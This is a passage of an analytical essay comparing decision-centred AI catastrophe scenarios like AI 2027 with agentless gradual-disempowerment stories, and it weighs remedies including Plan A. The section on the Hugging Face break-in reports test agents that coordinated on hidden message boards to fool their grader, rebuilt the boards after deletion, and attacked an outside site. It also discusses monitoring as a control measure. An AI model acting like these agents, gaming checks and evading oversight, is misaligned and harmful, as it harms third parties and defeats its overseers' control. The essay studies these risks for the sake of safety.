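They admit they don't have a tight argument that most existential risks work this way. Threats can also strengthen the response to them. After the September 2001 attacks, for instance, the American government gained money and powers to fight terrorism. A spiral requires the threat to weaken people faster than it alarms them. AI might do this more easily than a gang or a terrorist group, because people often become dependent on it while it is helping them.

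Suppose a power company buys an AI system to balance supply and demand across its grid. The system does this better than the engineers, so the company connects more of the grid to it. After several good years, the company closes its manual control room, and the engineers who could have run the grid by telephone retire without training anyone. Eventually the company can no longer return to manual control, though nobody decided to give up that option.

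Warnings also become harder to interpret. The AI fixes most faults before anyone sees them, so the remaining staff get little practice at recognising a serious one. They rely on the AI for the reports they would use to check it. A strange reading could mean a broken sensor, a cyberattack or a fault in the AI itself.

One winter night, the duty manager suspects the AI is making dangerous decisions. She can leave it on and risk wrecking the equipment, or switch it off and black out the region. Nobody knows how to restart the grid by hand. An inquiry would probably focus on her decision, but the company made the more important decision earlier, when it closed the control room.

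Invented figures can illustrate how much losing fallbacks can matter. Suppose a region faces ten crises in a decade. Each fallback, such as a manual control room or a neighbouring grid that can send power, has a one in four chance of failing in any crisis, independently of the others.

| Fallbacks left | Chance that all fail in one crisis | Chance that all fail at least once in ten crises |
|---|---|---|
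| 4 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 2 | 6% | 48% |
| 1 | 25% | 94% |

If the region has one fallback left, preventing one of the ten crises lowers the risk only from 94% to 92%. Restoring a second fallback lowers it to 48%. Real fallbacks might help less, because several that depend on the same AI could fail together.

The same reasoning helps explain why the October vote matters so much in *AI 2027*, since OpenBrain can still go back to an older model. It applies less well to Kendiukhov's scenario, where people have plenty of options but don't use them.

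### What speed changes

If the gang grew and drove out detectives twice as fast, the city would lose its ability to win in the third month instead of the sixth. Help that took four months to arrive from a neighbouring city would then come too late, although it would have been in time at the slower pace. Speed therefore matters most relative to how quickly people can respond.

Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* that with a fast enough takeoff, he would expect something more like the "caricature" of AI catastrophe, in which a single AI suddenly takes over. Critch, however, claimed in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that RAAPs can arise whatever the speed of the participants.

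The two claims are compatible. Competition takes time because participants have to react to one another and slow ones have to drop out, but automated firms could go through many rounds of this in a month. Critch also counts a race between AI companies to lower their safety standards as a RAAP, and that race could be well under way before takeoff begins. A fast takeoff might therefore confine the competition to a few laboratories without ending it. It would still leave little time for some of the slower changes in "Gradual Disempowerment", such as hospitals training fewer radiologists for a decade.

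Forecasts of that speed changed sharply in late 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed AI development. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

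They changed their minds after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the overall factor were 1.3 and AI's share were still 80%, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

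METR also found signs of acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before developers train it for tasks such as answering questions and solving problems. Pachocki (2026) had published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in the hope that developers would adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast.

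LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks in *gw's Shortform* that the acceleration may have a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, it produced a model that benefited from two years of research all at once, and it may then have quickly scaled up further with computing power it already had. If so, the acceleration should fade as OpenAI runs out of earlier work to catch up on. The faster trend had lasted only about nine months when METR published its analysis, so it is too early to rule out this explanation.

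Even a lasting acceleration would not be a complete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but noted that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Two models with the same loss could therefore have quite different abilities at release.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the AI Futures Project about what faster AI progress would lead to. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how soon its effects arrive. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

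If they are right, the slower versions of the production web, "Gradual Disempowerment" and Kasirzadeh's story become more relevant. Hospitals, banks and ministries would take years to reorganise around AI. People would have more time to notice problems, but also to get rid of their fallbacks.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, *AI 2027* becomes more relevant, and so does Hobbhahn's scenario, which also has AI replacing top researchers in 2027. In a takeoff this fast, a few companies and governments would make the important choices within months, using institutions much like today's. Kendiukhov's scenario could happen in either a fast or a slow takeoff, since it only needs AI to be slightly better than people in a few fields.

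Both forecasts could also be partly right, because AI companies can change much faster than most other organisations. An AI company can hand over its research to AI without asking a regulator or retraining a whole profession, but a hospital usually can't hand over patient care that way. Superhuman AI might arrive while most hospitals and power companies still had staff who could work without AI. People would then be better able to survive a breakdown than those in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, but their governments would have to make decisions about superhuman AI with very little experience of it.

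## What each kind of story shows and hides

A writer can often tell the same events as either kind of story. For example, a writer could retell *AI 2027* so that pressure decides the ending instead of a vote, or retell the production web so that directors, judges and diplomats have chances to stop it. Comparing the versions helps show what each original leaves out.

### The vote as a product of pressure

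A version of *AI 2027* without a decisive vote would start long before October 2027, and the scenario already contains many of the details that version would need. China's leader distrusts software companies and would rather build up manufacturing, but hawks in his party warn that he can't keep ignoring the AI race, and he gives in. OpenBrain's security staff want better protection against spies but mostly can't introduce measures that would slow research. By the autumn of 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Technology companies and intelligence agencies insist that human-level AI is inevitable and that America has to build it first.

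A committee then meets to discuss Agent-4. Its members have only circumstantial evidence, a rival is two months behind, and a proposed compromise would let work continue at almost full speed. Some members will lose power if they vote to stop. Ten other people in the same jobs would probably vote to let the work continue too. Afterwards, OpenBrain leaves most of the monitoring to Agent-2, which is hopelessly outdated, because the company finds it hard to justify spending more to run a less capable AI. Officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who rely on it, much as firms without management software lose out in the production web.

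This version explains why a committee would be more likely to continue than to stop, which the original only stipulates. It also makes the October meeting look less unusual. If a rival close behind and ambiguous evidence are enough for a committee to vote to continue, other companies' committees will do the same, and so will this one at its next meeting.

But pressure explains the vote better than it explains the refusal of a treaty a month later. The committee's main reason for continuing is that China would not stop, yet China has already joined European leaders, India, Israel and Russia in demanding a pause. The President then turns down China's offer of a treaty because America is winning. A fear that China would cheat could make the refusal look forced, but *AI 2027* doesn't give that reason. People who race only because they have to should welcome a treaty. A retelling based only on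 competition would hide the fact that these people want to win.

The retelling also loses the evidence about Agent-4. Readers of the original can ask whether the committee should have given more weight to the noise test or the probes, but that question hardly seems worth asking if any committee would have continued anyway.

### How much one vote counts

A calculation shows how pressure and individual choice can both matter. Suppose the ten members vote independently, and six votes are needed to continue. Each member votes to continue with the same probability, *p*, which represents the pressure they share. A member's vote decides the result if exactly five of the other nine vote to continue. There are 126 ways to choose those five, so the chance of this is 126 × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)⁴.

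| Chance that each member votes to continue | Chance that the committee continues | Chance that one given member is decisive | Chance that it continues if one member is certain to vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 63% | 25% | 48% |
| 70% | 85% | 17% | 73% |
| 80% | 97% | 7% | 91% |

With no pressure either way, a member has a one in four chance of casting the deciding vote. Under strong pressure, when each member is 80% likely to vote to continue, that chance falls to 7%. Even a member who was certain to vote no would lower the committee's chance of continuing only from 97% to 91%. Easing the pressure on everyone would lower it further. If new intelligence showed that DeepCent was further behind than people thought, and each member's probability of voting to continue fell to 70%, the committee's chance of continuing would fall to 85%. If each member's probability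 fell to 50%, the committee's chance would fall to 38%.

The scenario's two 6–4 votes fit moderate pressure better than strong pressure. If each member had an 80% chance of voting to continue, the committee would vote 6–4 to slow down about once in 180 votes. At 50%, it would do so about once in five. Readers who find both endings believable therefore assume, perhaps without noticing, that the members are fairly free to choose.

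Real committee members also influence one another. Suppose the safety team's briefing either fails to convince the members, leaving each with an 80% chance of voting to continue, or alarms them all, leaving each with a 20% chance. If both outcomes are equally likely, the committee continues 49% of the time. An outsider could hardly predict the result, yet any one member would be decisive only about 4% of the time. The briefing matters far more than any single vote. In *AI 2027*, the chief executive who pretends to be neutral and proposes the compromise may therefore have more influence than any of the ten people who vote on it.

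### The production web as a series of choices

The directors, regulators and governments in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* could all have acted differently. When citizens call for a shutdown that would mean civil war, Critch ends the episode with the words "so no shutdown occurs", although somebody must have decided not to attempt one.

In a retelling built on choices, the directors of a large construction company might vote 5–4 in the third year to let their software sign contracts without their approval. In the fourth year, a finance minister exempts automated firms from explaining how their spending benefits the public, and factories soon move to the minister's country. Consumer groups then take several automated firms to court. The judge accepts that nobody understands what the firms are doing, but the legal test is whether consumers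 are worse off, and prices have fallen.

In the sixth year, diplomats from the largest economies try to agree on common reporting rules. They settle almost everything except who may inspect whose factories, and two delegations go home. (Critch's story has no such talks, but they would clearly fit, since its countries loosen their rules one by one.) Two years later, a cabinet asks its generals what a shutdown would require, is told it would require a civil war, and decides against a shutdown.

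Telling the story this way separates choices that look alike in the original. If the construction company's directors had refused, a competitor would probably have taken their customers. If the minister had refused, another small country might have made the same offer. But the judge's ruling affects every firm in the country, and legislators could change the law behind it. The two delegations may matter most, because they represent economies too large for any other country to replace.

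The most useful choice came early, as it did for the power company that closed its control room. In the fourth year, the cabinet could have acted by giving up some economic growth, whereas acting later would have meant a civil war.

The main drawback is that a 5–4 vote makes the disaster look like bad luck, as if one wiser director could have saved everyone. A scene set in one boardroom can't show what happens when thousands of boards face the same question. Suppose 1,000 equally large companies consider unsupervised contracts and 900 refuse. The other 100 start with a tenth of the market. If they then outgrow the rest by 20% a year, they will have half the market in about 12 years, even if no other board changes its mind.

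### The break-in at Hugging Face

People have explained one real event in both ways. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, to test how well its models could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days.

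Many of the agents that found the board were working on tasks they had no legitimate way to finish. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents there mostly had the same problem, and they worked together on ways to fool the program they thought would grade them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. They had misunderstood it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

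The agents kept cooperating despite several losses. Earlier in July, OpenAI had rebuilt the service that hosted a previous message board. This erased the board as a side effect, but agents created new ones within days. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with a larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Different agents led the attack itself. Some agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join, but it continued without them.

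This resembles a RAAP, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single internal model, so it isn't surprising that one could take over from another, and this reveals little about what would have happened with a different model. Activity also fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Because many ordinary participants stopped along with the coordinators, nobody can tell whether the attack depended on its leaders.

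California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, attributes the Hugging Face hack to OpenAI's choices. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI decided to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

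OpenAI's own account supports part of his case. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about and restarted the tests. It did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on those tests, although it used them on most of its internal coding agents. The company estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The July version might have done less well, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

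Whether the break-in counts as agentless depends on whose choices we imagine changing. A single agent's refusal wouldn't have prevented it, since several agents refused and it still happened. If OpenAI's managers had decided to monitor the tests, they probably would have prevented it, or at least shortened it. It is harder to know whether managers at another company would have decided to monitor them. METR mentions reports that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, which suggests that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI's models.

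OpenAI has made a similar point in its defence. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a reason to doubt that changing one company will be enough, but it is a poor excuse for OpenAI, which had more reason to expect the problem because it was widely known.

Bonta blames individual decisions, but also an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. If he is right, replacing one manager might have changed little, but the company's leaders could still have changed the culture.

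The explanations also differ because they serve different purposes. OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigation would not assess the company's safeguards, so METR's report concentrates on the agents. California can't sue the 700 agents, so a lawsuit has to name a person or company as the defendant. METR's investigators also had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts, mainly a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, so the joint-action account calls for some caution.

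### Uncertain steps and missing people

Decision-centred scenarios are weak as forecasts because they depend on long chains of steps. Even a sequence of five steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the last, has only a 17% chance of happening in full.

The best reply is that people could reach the same ending by other routes. If each of the five steps could happen in two independent ways, each with a 70% chance, every step would have a 91% chance and the whole sequence a 62% chance. *AI 2027* may work like this in places, because the race ending also follows if nobody catches Agent-4. But if other routes lead to the same ending, the particular vote matters less, and the scenario is more like an agentless story.

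Agentless stories also have uncertain steps, but these steps are easier to overlook when nobody has written them out. "Firms hand over more decisions to AI" sounds like one step, but it might require reliable software, willing insurers, permissive regulators and customers who don't object. Different routes to failure may also depend on the same assumption. Jedlička observes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A ten-year halt would block most of these routes at once. *AI 2027* also assumes uninterrupted progress, and requires it to be much faster.

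Decision-centred scenarios also leave out most of the people AI affects. In *AI 2027*, workers who lose their jobs appear mainly as protesters and part of the public backlash. Allied governments discover that OpenBrain has been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models, and can do little except complain. The firms that buy AI products barely appear. The scenario doesn't show what a trade union, a hospital board or the government of Brazil might do.

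Kokotajlo and his co-authors could reply that this is a deliberate prediction, because those people will have very little influence if one company gains superhuman AI within months and keeps it secret. That reply is good for a takeoff as fast as theirs, but not for one that gives people years to respond.

### What would count as evidence

Agentless stories rarely give dates, and it is hard to see how they could. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. It also points out that the danger comes from AI being good at many tasks, which people largely want. This makes early signs hard to recognize. If a hospital hands its scheduling to AI and treats more patients, that might be a first step towards disempowerment or just an improvement in how the hospital runs.

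*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a stricter standard for permanent disempowerment than rising automation. Surviving humans must have lost the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, with no realistic way of ever regaining it.

By this standard, attempts to reverse course are better evidence of whether governments are losing control than figures on AI use. Suppose a country removes AI from its tax office after a scandal and is collecting taxes normally again within a month. That would count against the claim that governments are losing control, even if the office had automated 95% of its work. If ten countries tried this and all gave up, that would support the claim. Even ten failures could not establish that the loss was permanent, because people who fail to regain control within five years might still do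 so decades later.

Defenders of agentless stories can also answer that researchers can test the mechanism without waiting for the ending. The study of German petrol stations did this for pricing software. Researchers could similarly follow firms that keep human oversight and firms that drop it. If the firms that kept it also kept their customers year after year, Critch's claim about competition would look weak.

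Decision-centred scenarios are easier to test, but mostly in their forecasts about technology. If a real committee voted to continue, nobody could find out what would have happened had it voted to stop. The incident at Hugging Face is unusual because OpenAI could afterwards run its monitors on what the agents had done.

### Inevitability

Someone who reads that a catastrophe would happen whoever took part may conclude, contrary to Critch's intention, that trying to prevent it is pointless. Critch thinks the problems are tractable, though he didn't expect his stories to convince readers of this. He looks for control loops because people can intervene in them without knowing which company will automate first. He also argues that some RAAPs protect people, so a robust process isn't necessarily harmful.

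Stories with agents can also sound inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares how three very different voices in the AI debate describe the future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that an arms race is rapidly approaching a point beyond which humans can't control AI. The investor Marc Andreessen expects markets to bring progress. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) argues that AI will deepen existing injustices unless communities organise against it. The paper finds determinism in all three, although Andreessen and DAIR reject it in principle.

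The charge of fatalism seems unfair to DAIR, at least as the paper describes its position. Predicting that things will go badly unless people act gives them a reason to act. Much the same applies to Critch. A story becomes fatalistic when its author predicts a bad outcome without saying that people could prevent it, or makes preventing it depend on a condition that nobody could meet.

Decision-centred scenarios can discourage people too. Readers who believe that ten people will decide everything, and don't expect to be one of them, may feel they can only wait. Claims of inevitability can also serve the people who make them. In *AI 2027*, the companies and agencies that call human-level AI inevitable want permission to build it.

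### Responsibility

If competition explains a disaster, the people who took part can say that anyone in their position would have done the same. Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility shared among many groups can become an "accountability sink", where in practice nobody is responsible. They say sharing can also help, because each group can provide its own safeguards in case another's fail. The experts they surveyed gave primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to those who govern it. They gave moderate to high responsibility for many of the risks to organisations that deploy AI, companies that provide its infrastructure, and users.

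The imaginary committee helps to show that people can be responsible for a decision even if none of them could have changed it alone. If the committee votes 6–4 to continue, any one of the six could have changed the result by voting no. If it votes 8–2, none of the eight could have, because seven votes would still have been enough. It would be odd if two extra votes for a bad decision made all eight members innocent. By the same reasoning, a company isn't innocent just because a rival would have built the same system.

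Someone who prefers agentless explanations can accept this and still say that responsibility should depend on power. A minister who writes the rules for every firm, or the head of a company that leads its field, can do much more about competition than a manager who buys software. This answers the charge that agentless stories excuse everyone, but only if the writer identifies who had the power to change the situation, rather than just blaming "market forces" that a few governments could have altered.

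Decision-centred stories also hide some people's responsibility. The OpenBrain committee has only weeks to learn about a system the company spent years preparing to build. A reader who blames only the six people who voted to continue overlooks the legislators who could have required outside testing long before the vote, the investors who could have asked about safety, and the managers who could have listened to their security staff.

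| | Decision-centred scenarios | Agentless stories |
|---|---|---|
| What they show best | What particular people know and could do | Why replacing those people might not help |
| What they tend to hide | Workers, users, adopting firms and most countries | Leaders who could change the rules |
| Weakness as forecasts | Several uncertain steps must all go one way | Few dates, and early signs that also fit success |
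| Best reply | Other routes may lead to the same ending | Researchers can test the mechanism first |
| Whom they may excuse | Everyone outside the room | Powerful people who blame the situation |
| The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI tested dangerous models without its usual monitoring | Agents with the same problem joined forces, and refusals didn't stop them |

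## What each kind of story recommends doing

The stories suggest some remedies that a single company can adopt and others that must apply to all companies at once, and a remedy that works well in one story may do little in another. OpenAI, for example, could probably have caught the break-in at Hugging Face earlier by running monitors it already had. But if companies skip monitoring because it slows them down relative to their rivals, a remedy has to cover them all.

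### Helping people judge a suspect AI

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* votes on ambiguous evidence, so better tests are an obvious place to start. Suppose the members see a 30% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, and their probe raises an alarm for 80% of misaligned systems but also for 40% of safe ones. An alarm should raise their estimate only to 46%, and a member who wants to continue can reasonably play it down. If researchers cut the false alarm rate to 5%, the same alarm would raise the estimate to 87%.

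People with evidence also need a way to pass it on. The committee exists only because somebody leaked a memo to a newspaper. Legal protection for whistleblowers would let worried staff go straight to officials without risking their careers. It is one of the near-term measures Daniel Kokotajlo supports in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Wider membership would also help, because OpenBrain's leaders lose power if they vote to stop, while an outside scientist or a legislator has less at stake. But outsiders who learn everything from the company's briefings may defer to it, so they would need their own experts and direct access to the safety team.

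The number of votes required to continue may matter more than who the members are. If each of ten members independently has an 80% chance of voting to continue, the work continues 97% of the time when six votes are required and 68% of the time when eight are. If each member's chance is 60%, the same change lowers the figure from 63% to 17%. A government could adopt such a rule years before anyone builds a system like Agent-4, when nobody yet knows whose project it would stop. But a president who badly wanted to continue might change the rule.

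A vote to halt a model also has to work in practice. In the AI Futures Project's scenario with rival companies, the President shuts Agent-4 down, but hackers have already taken a copy to China. The company therefore needs good security before the vote, and an older model or human staff who can take over when it switches the new one off.

None of this would do much to stop a production web. If a regulator halted the management software that a fifth of automated firms used, those firms would buy a competitor's. The halt would matter more if nearly every firm depended on the same model, or if the regulator could halt every model with the same fault. A halt might also show how dependent the firms had become. If a company can't operate for a week without its software, it is better to find that out early.

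Whistleblowers would have less to reveal in the production web, because much of what goes wrong there happens openly. They could still help sustain agreements between firms, because an employee may be the only person able to report that a firm has dropped human oversight.

### Keeping institutions dependent on people

Kulveit and colleagues sort the remedies for gradual disempowerment into four groups: measuring the problem, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole systems.

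AI's share of income is hard to measure because national accounts divide income between labour and capital, and they count an automated firm's profits as capital whether a person or an AI decides how to spend them. Kulveit and colleagues would measure AI's share separately, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends unsupervised. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can follow it. These are proxies, so they could fail in the way Christiano describes. For example, a parliament under pressure to simplify its laws might pass very short ones and leave the details to regulations that AI writes.

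To limit AI's influence, governments could require human approval for critical decisions and restrict what AI systems may own. They could also tax AI revenue progressively and use the money to support households and pay for human work in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because they give up some of the benefits of AI, and people gain more from evading them as the lost benefits grow.

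Suppose a law says that a person must approve every large loan. At first the delay costs a bank 1% of its profit, and a fine of 5% is enough to make it comply. Later, AI systems can settle in seconds what takes the staff a day, and the delay costs 20%. The bank would now rather pay the fine, or it might hire someone to click "approve" a thousand times a day, which obeys the law without any person really deciding.

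Countries face a similar temptation. If two economies start equal and the one with strict limits on AI grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 8%, the second will be about 2.6 times as large after 20 years. The most powerful countries could then be the ones whose people had given up the most control. Limits can still give people more time, but they won't last without international agreement.

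Strengthening people's influence would give up less. Governments could make democratic processes faster and more representative, or require AI systems to produce laws and scientific work that people can understand. AI delegates could represent people in negotiations too fast or too numerous for them to attend. This would help only if the delegates were faithful, and Critch and Christiano disagree about how far alignment can be relied on. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a direct democracy might be more vulnerable to harmful cultural changes, since the state would follow whatever voters had come to want.

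The fourth group, system-wide alignment, is still mostly a research programme. It would study how to keep a civilisation of people, institutions and AIs serving human interests, drawing on fields such as ecology and institutional economics. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that researchers lack a compelling account of what success would be.

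Critch's stories suggest intervening in the competition itself. A government can make dropping oversight unprofitable for every firm, as the charge does in the two-firm game, but it must set the fine high enough to account for firms that escape detection. If inspectors catch one in ten firms that drop oversight, the fine must be more than ten times what a firm gains by doing so.

Firms could also sign an agreement that takes effect only once companies with, say, 90% of the market have joined, so no firm would have to slow down alone. Competition law might get in the way, as it does for the boards in Critch's exchange with Christiano, so legislators would have to exempt agreements about safety. The exemption would need to be narrow, or firms could use it to agree on prices, and the pricing experiments suggest that their software may already be good at keeping prices high.

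A tax on automation would help the committee very little in October 2027. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 for its own research, so there may be no customer payments to tax, and the committee would still fear DeepCent. A tax on computing used for AI research might have slowed OpenBrain earlier, but if only the United States imposed it, it would have reduced the company's lead and made the committee more anxious. A rule that AIs must communicate in language people can read would help far more, as it does in the slowdown ending.

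### Remedies that help in both stories, and one that divides them

The measures that carry over best make it cheaper to stop, or easier to see what an AI is doing.

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In the production web |
|---|---|---|
| Readable communication between AIs | Investigators can catch copies contradicting one another | Auditors and courts can follow deals between firms |
| Working fallbacks, such as an older model or trained staff | The committee can stop without losing everything | Firms can leave the web and still operate |
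| Monitoring by AIs from other developers | The committee doesn't depend on Agent-4 to judge its successor | Regulators don't depend on the firms' own software |
| A verified international slowdown | Stopping no longer hands the lead to China | Countries can't attract firms by loosening their rules |
| Merging AI projects | The merged project can afford to slow down | There are fewer rivals, but everyone depends on them |

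Merging projects is the hardest to judge. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the merger stops the domestic race and gives the safety team more room to work, but it leaves a very small group in charge of the AIs.

Neither one project nor many is clearly safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each project has a 5% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 23% with five projects and 64% with twenty. Merging projects would reduce this risk, but a single project might also have a 30% chance of making its leaders dictators, in which case five rivals could be safer.

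A better approach is to make each project less dangerous. If outside scrutiny cut each project's risk from 5% to 0.5%, twenty projects would carry a combined risk of about 10%, and no single one would hold all the power. This calculation assumes the risks are independent, but real projects would copy one another's methods and might share a flaw. Still, this is why someone worried about both accidents and dictatorship might want many companies to operate in the open, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project came to recommend.

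### A deal between the United States and China

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that sets out a proposal called Plan A. Its six writers include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*. They present the American decision to adopt the plan as a recommendation, and what follows from it as a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

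The deal depends on controlling AI chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed buyer. Existing chips are mostly in enormous data centres, and sales records help locate the rest. The two countries move the chips they find into licensed sites, where each can audit the other's activity. The group estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

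The two governments then ban runaway research in which AI rapidly improves AI. Companies must publish their research, including how they train their models. They keep their customers' conversations private, and Kokotajlo told Axios that they would share "everything but the model weights". Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s, they all pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Those AIs work on alignment while AIs from other companies watch them. If the AIs don't solve the problem, the pause can continue.

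A pause would ordinarily let computing power accumulate, so that if the deal collapsed, the race would restart faster than before. Under the plan, this is addressed by mutually assured compute destruction, which means each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed, perhaps by using built-in switches. Another option is to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each country could disable the other's without attacking its territory.

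Under Plan A, the committee members in *AI 2027* could have voted to stop without expecting China to overtake them, and outside scientists could have checked the evidence about Agent-4. The plan would also have reduced the pressure behind the vote, since a company gains less from a secret breakthrough if everyone has to publish. Yet the plan itself begins with an unusual decision by two leaders. That decision changes the conditions under which thousands of later choices are made, which is probably the most valuable kind of choice in any of these stories.

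The plan does less to reduce people's dependence on the state. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and everyone else lives on a "citizens' dividend". Countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and trading permits under the cap, and the proceeds help pay for the dividend. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for very rapidly falling prices. People would be rich, but they would have almost no work to withhold if the government mistreated them, so the plan shifts the burden in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

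Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". He hopes that honest AI advisers will help voters notice when they are losing power, and that public research will stop leaders from secretly making AIs loyal to themselves. Those safeguards would help most while voters could still remove a government. In Alexander's account, people continue to make policy, but AIs eventually get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Researchers are very confident that these AIs are aligned.

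Plan A therefore deals with racing better than with dependence. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some protections, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates. A dividend would be safer if a country had already settled who controlled it and what would happen if the government stopped paying.

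### What critics say about Plan A

Many critics don't accept that there is an emergency. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the engineer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), points out that a chip takes three months to make, that parts arrive late, break or don't meet the specification, and that more intelligence can't make the boat from China go faster. This is a good reason to doubt the plan's forecasts of economic growth, which reach about 85% a year by 2032–33, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because an AI doesn't need a new factory to deceive its developers or break into another company's computers. Slow, difficult chip production also makes the deal easier to enforce, since nobody can quickly build a secret supply of chips.

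Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) collected many other objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the plan's restrictions would lead to authoritarian government, despite its writers' intentions. He would prefer measures such as outside audits, and says he would reconsider if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff and a real risk of losing control. Mowshowitz replies that Naam is comparing the plan with a future in which AI advances freely and nothing goes badly wrong. That is fair, but Naam's worry remains even if the risk is real. Inspectors who can enter any data centre would be dangerous under a bad government, which is one reason to publish their findings.

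Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, isn't sure which side is right about the speed of AI. He suggests agreeing in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an engineered super-pandemic. Both sceptics and worried people could sign, since sceptics expect the events not to happen and worried people expect that they will. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have passed earlier warning signs without stopping. The choice of events is also a problem, because although unemployment might rise early enough to be a useful warning, a government that waited for a super-pandemic could be too late.

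Other critics doubt that America and China would sign. One thinks China would accept equality with America but not a deal that locked in an American advantage, and Plan A does lock in some advantage in computing power. Kokotajlo replies that America would give up its lead in algorithms, because China could read all the published research, and that negotiators could adjust the terms. He thinks China might agree if it started taking loss of control seriously, or realised that it wasn't going to catch up. The plan's writers put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

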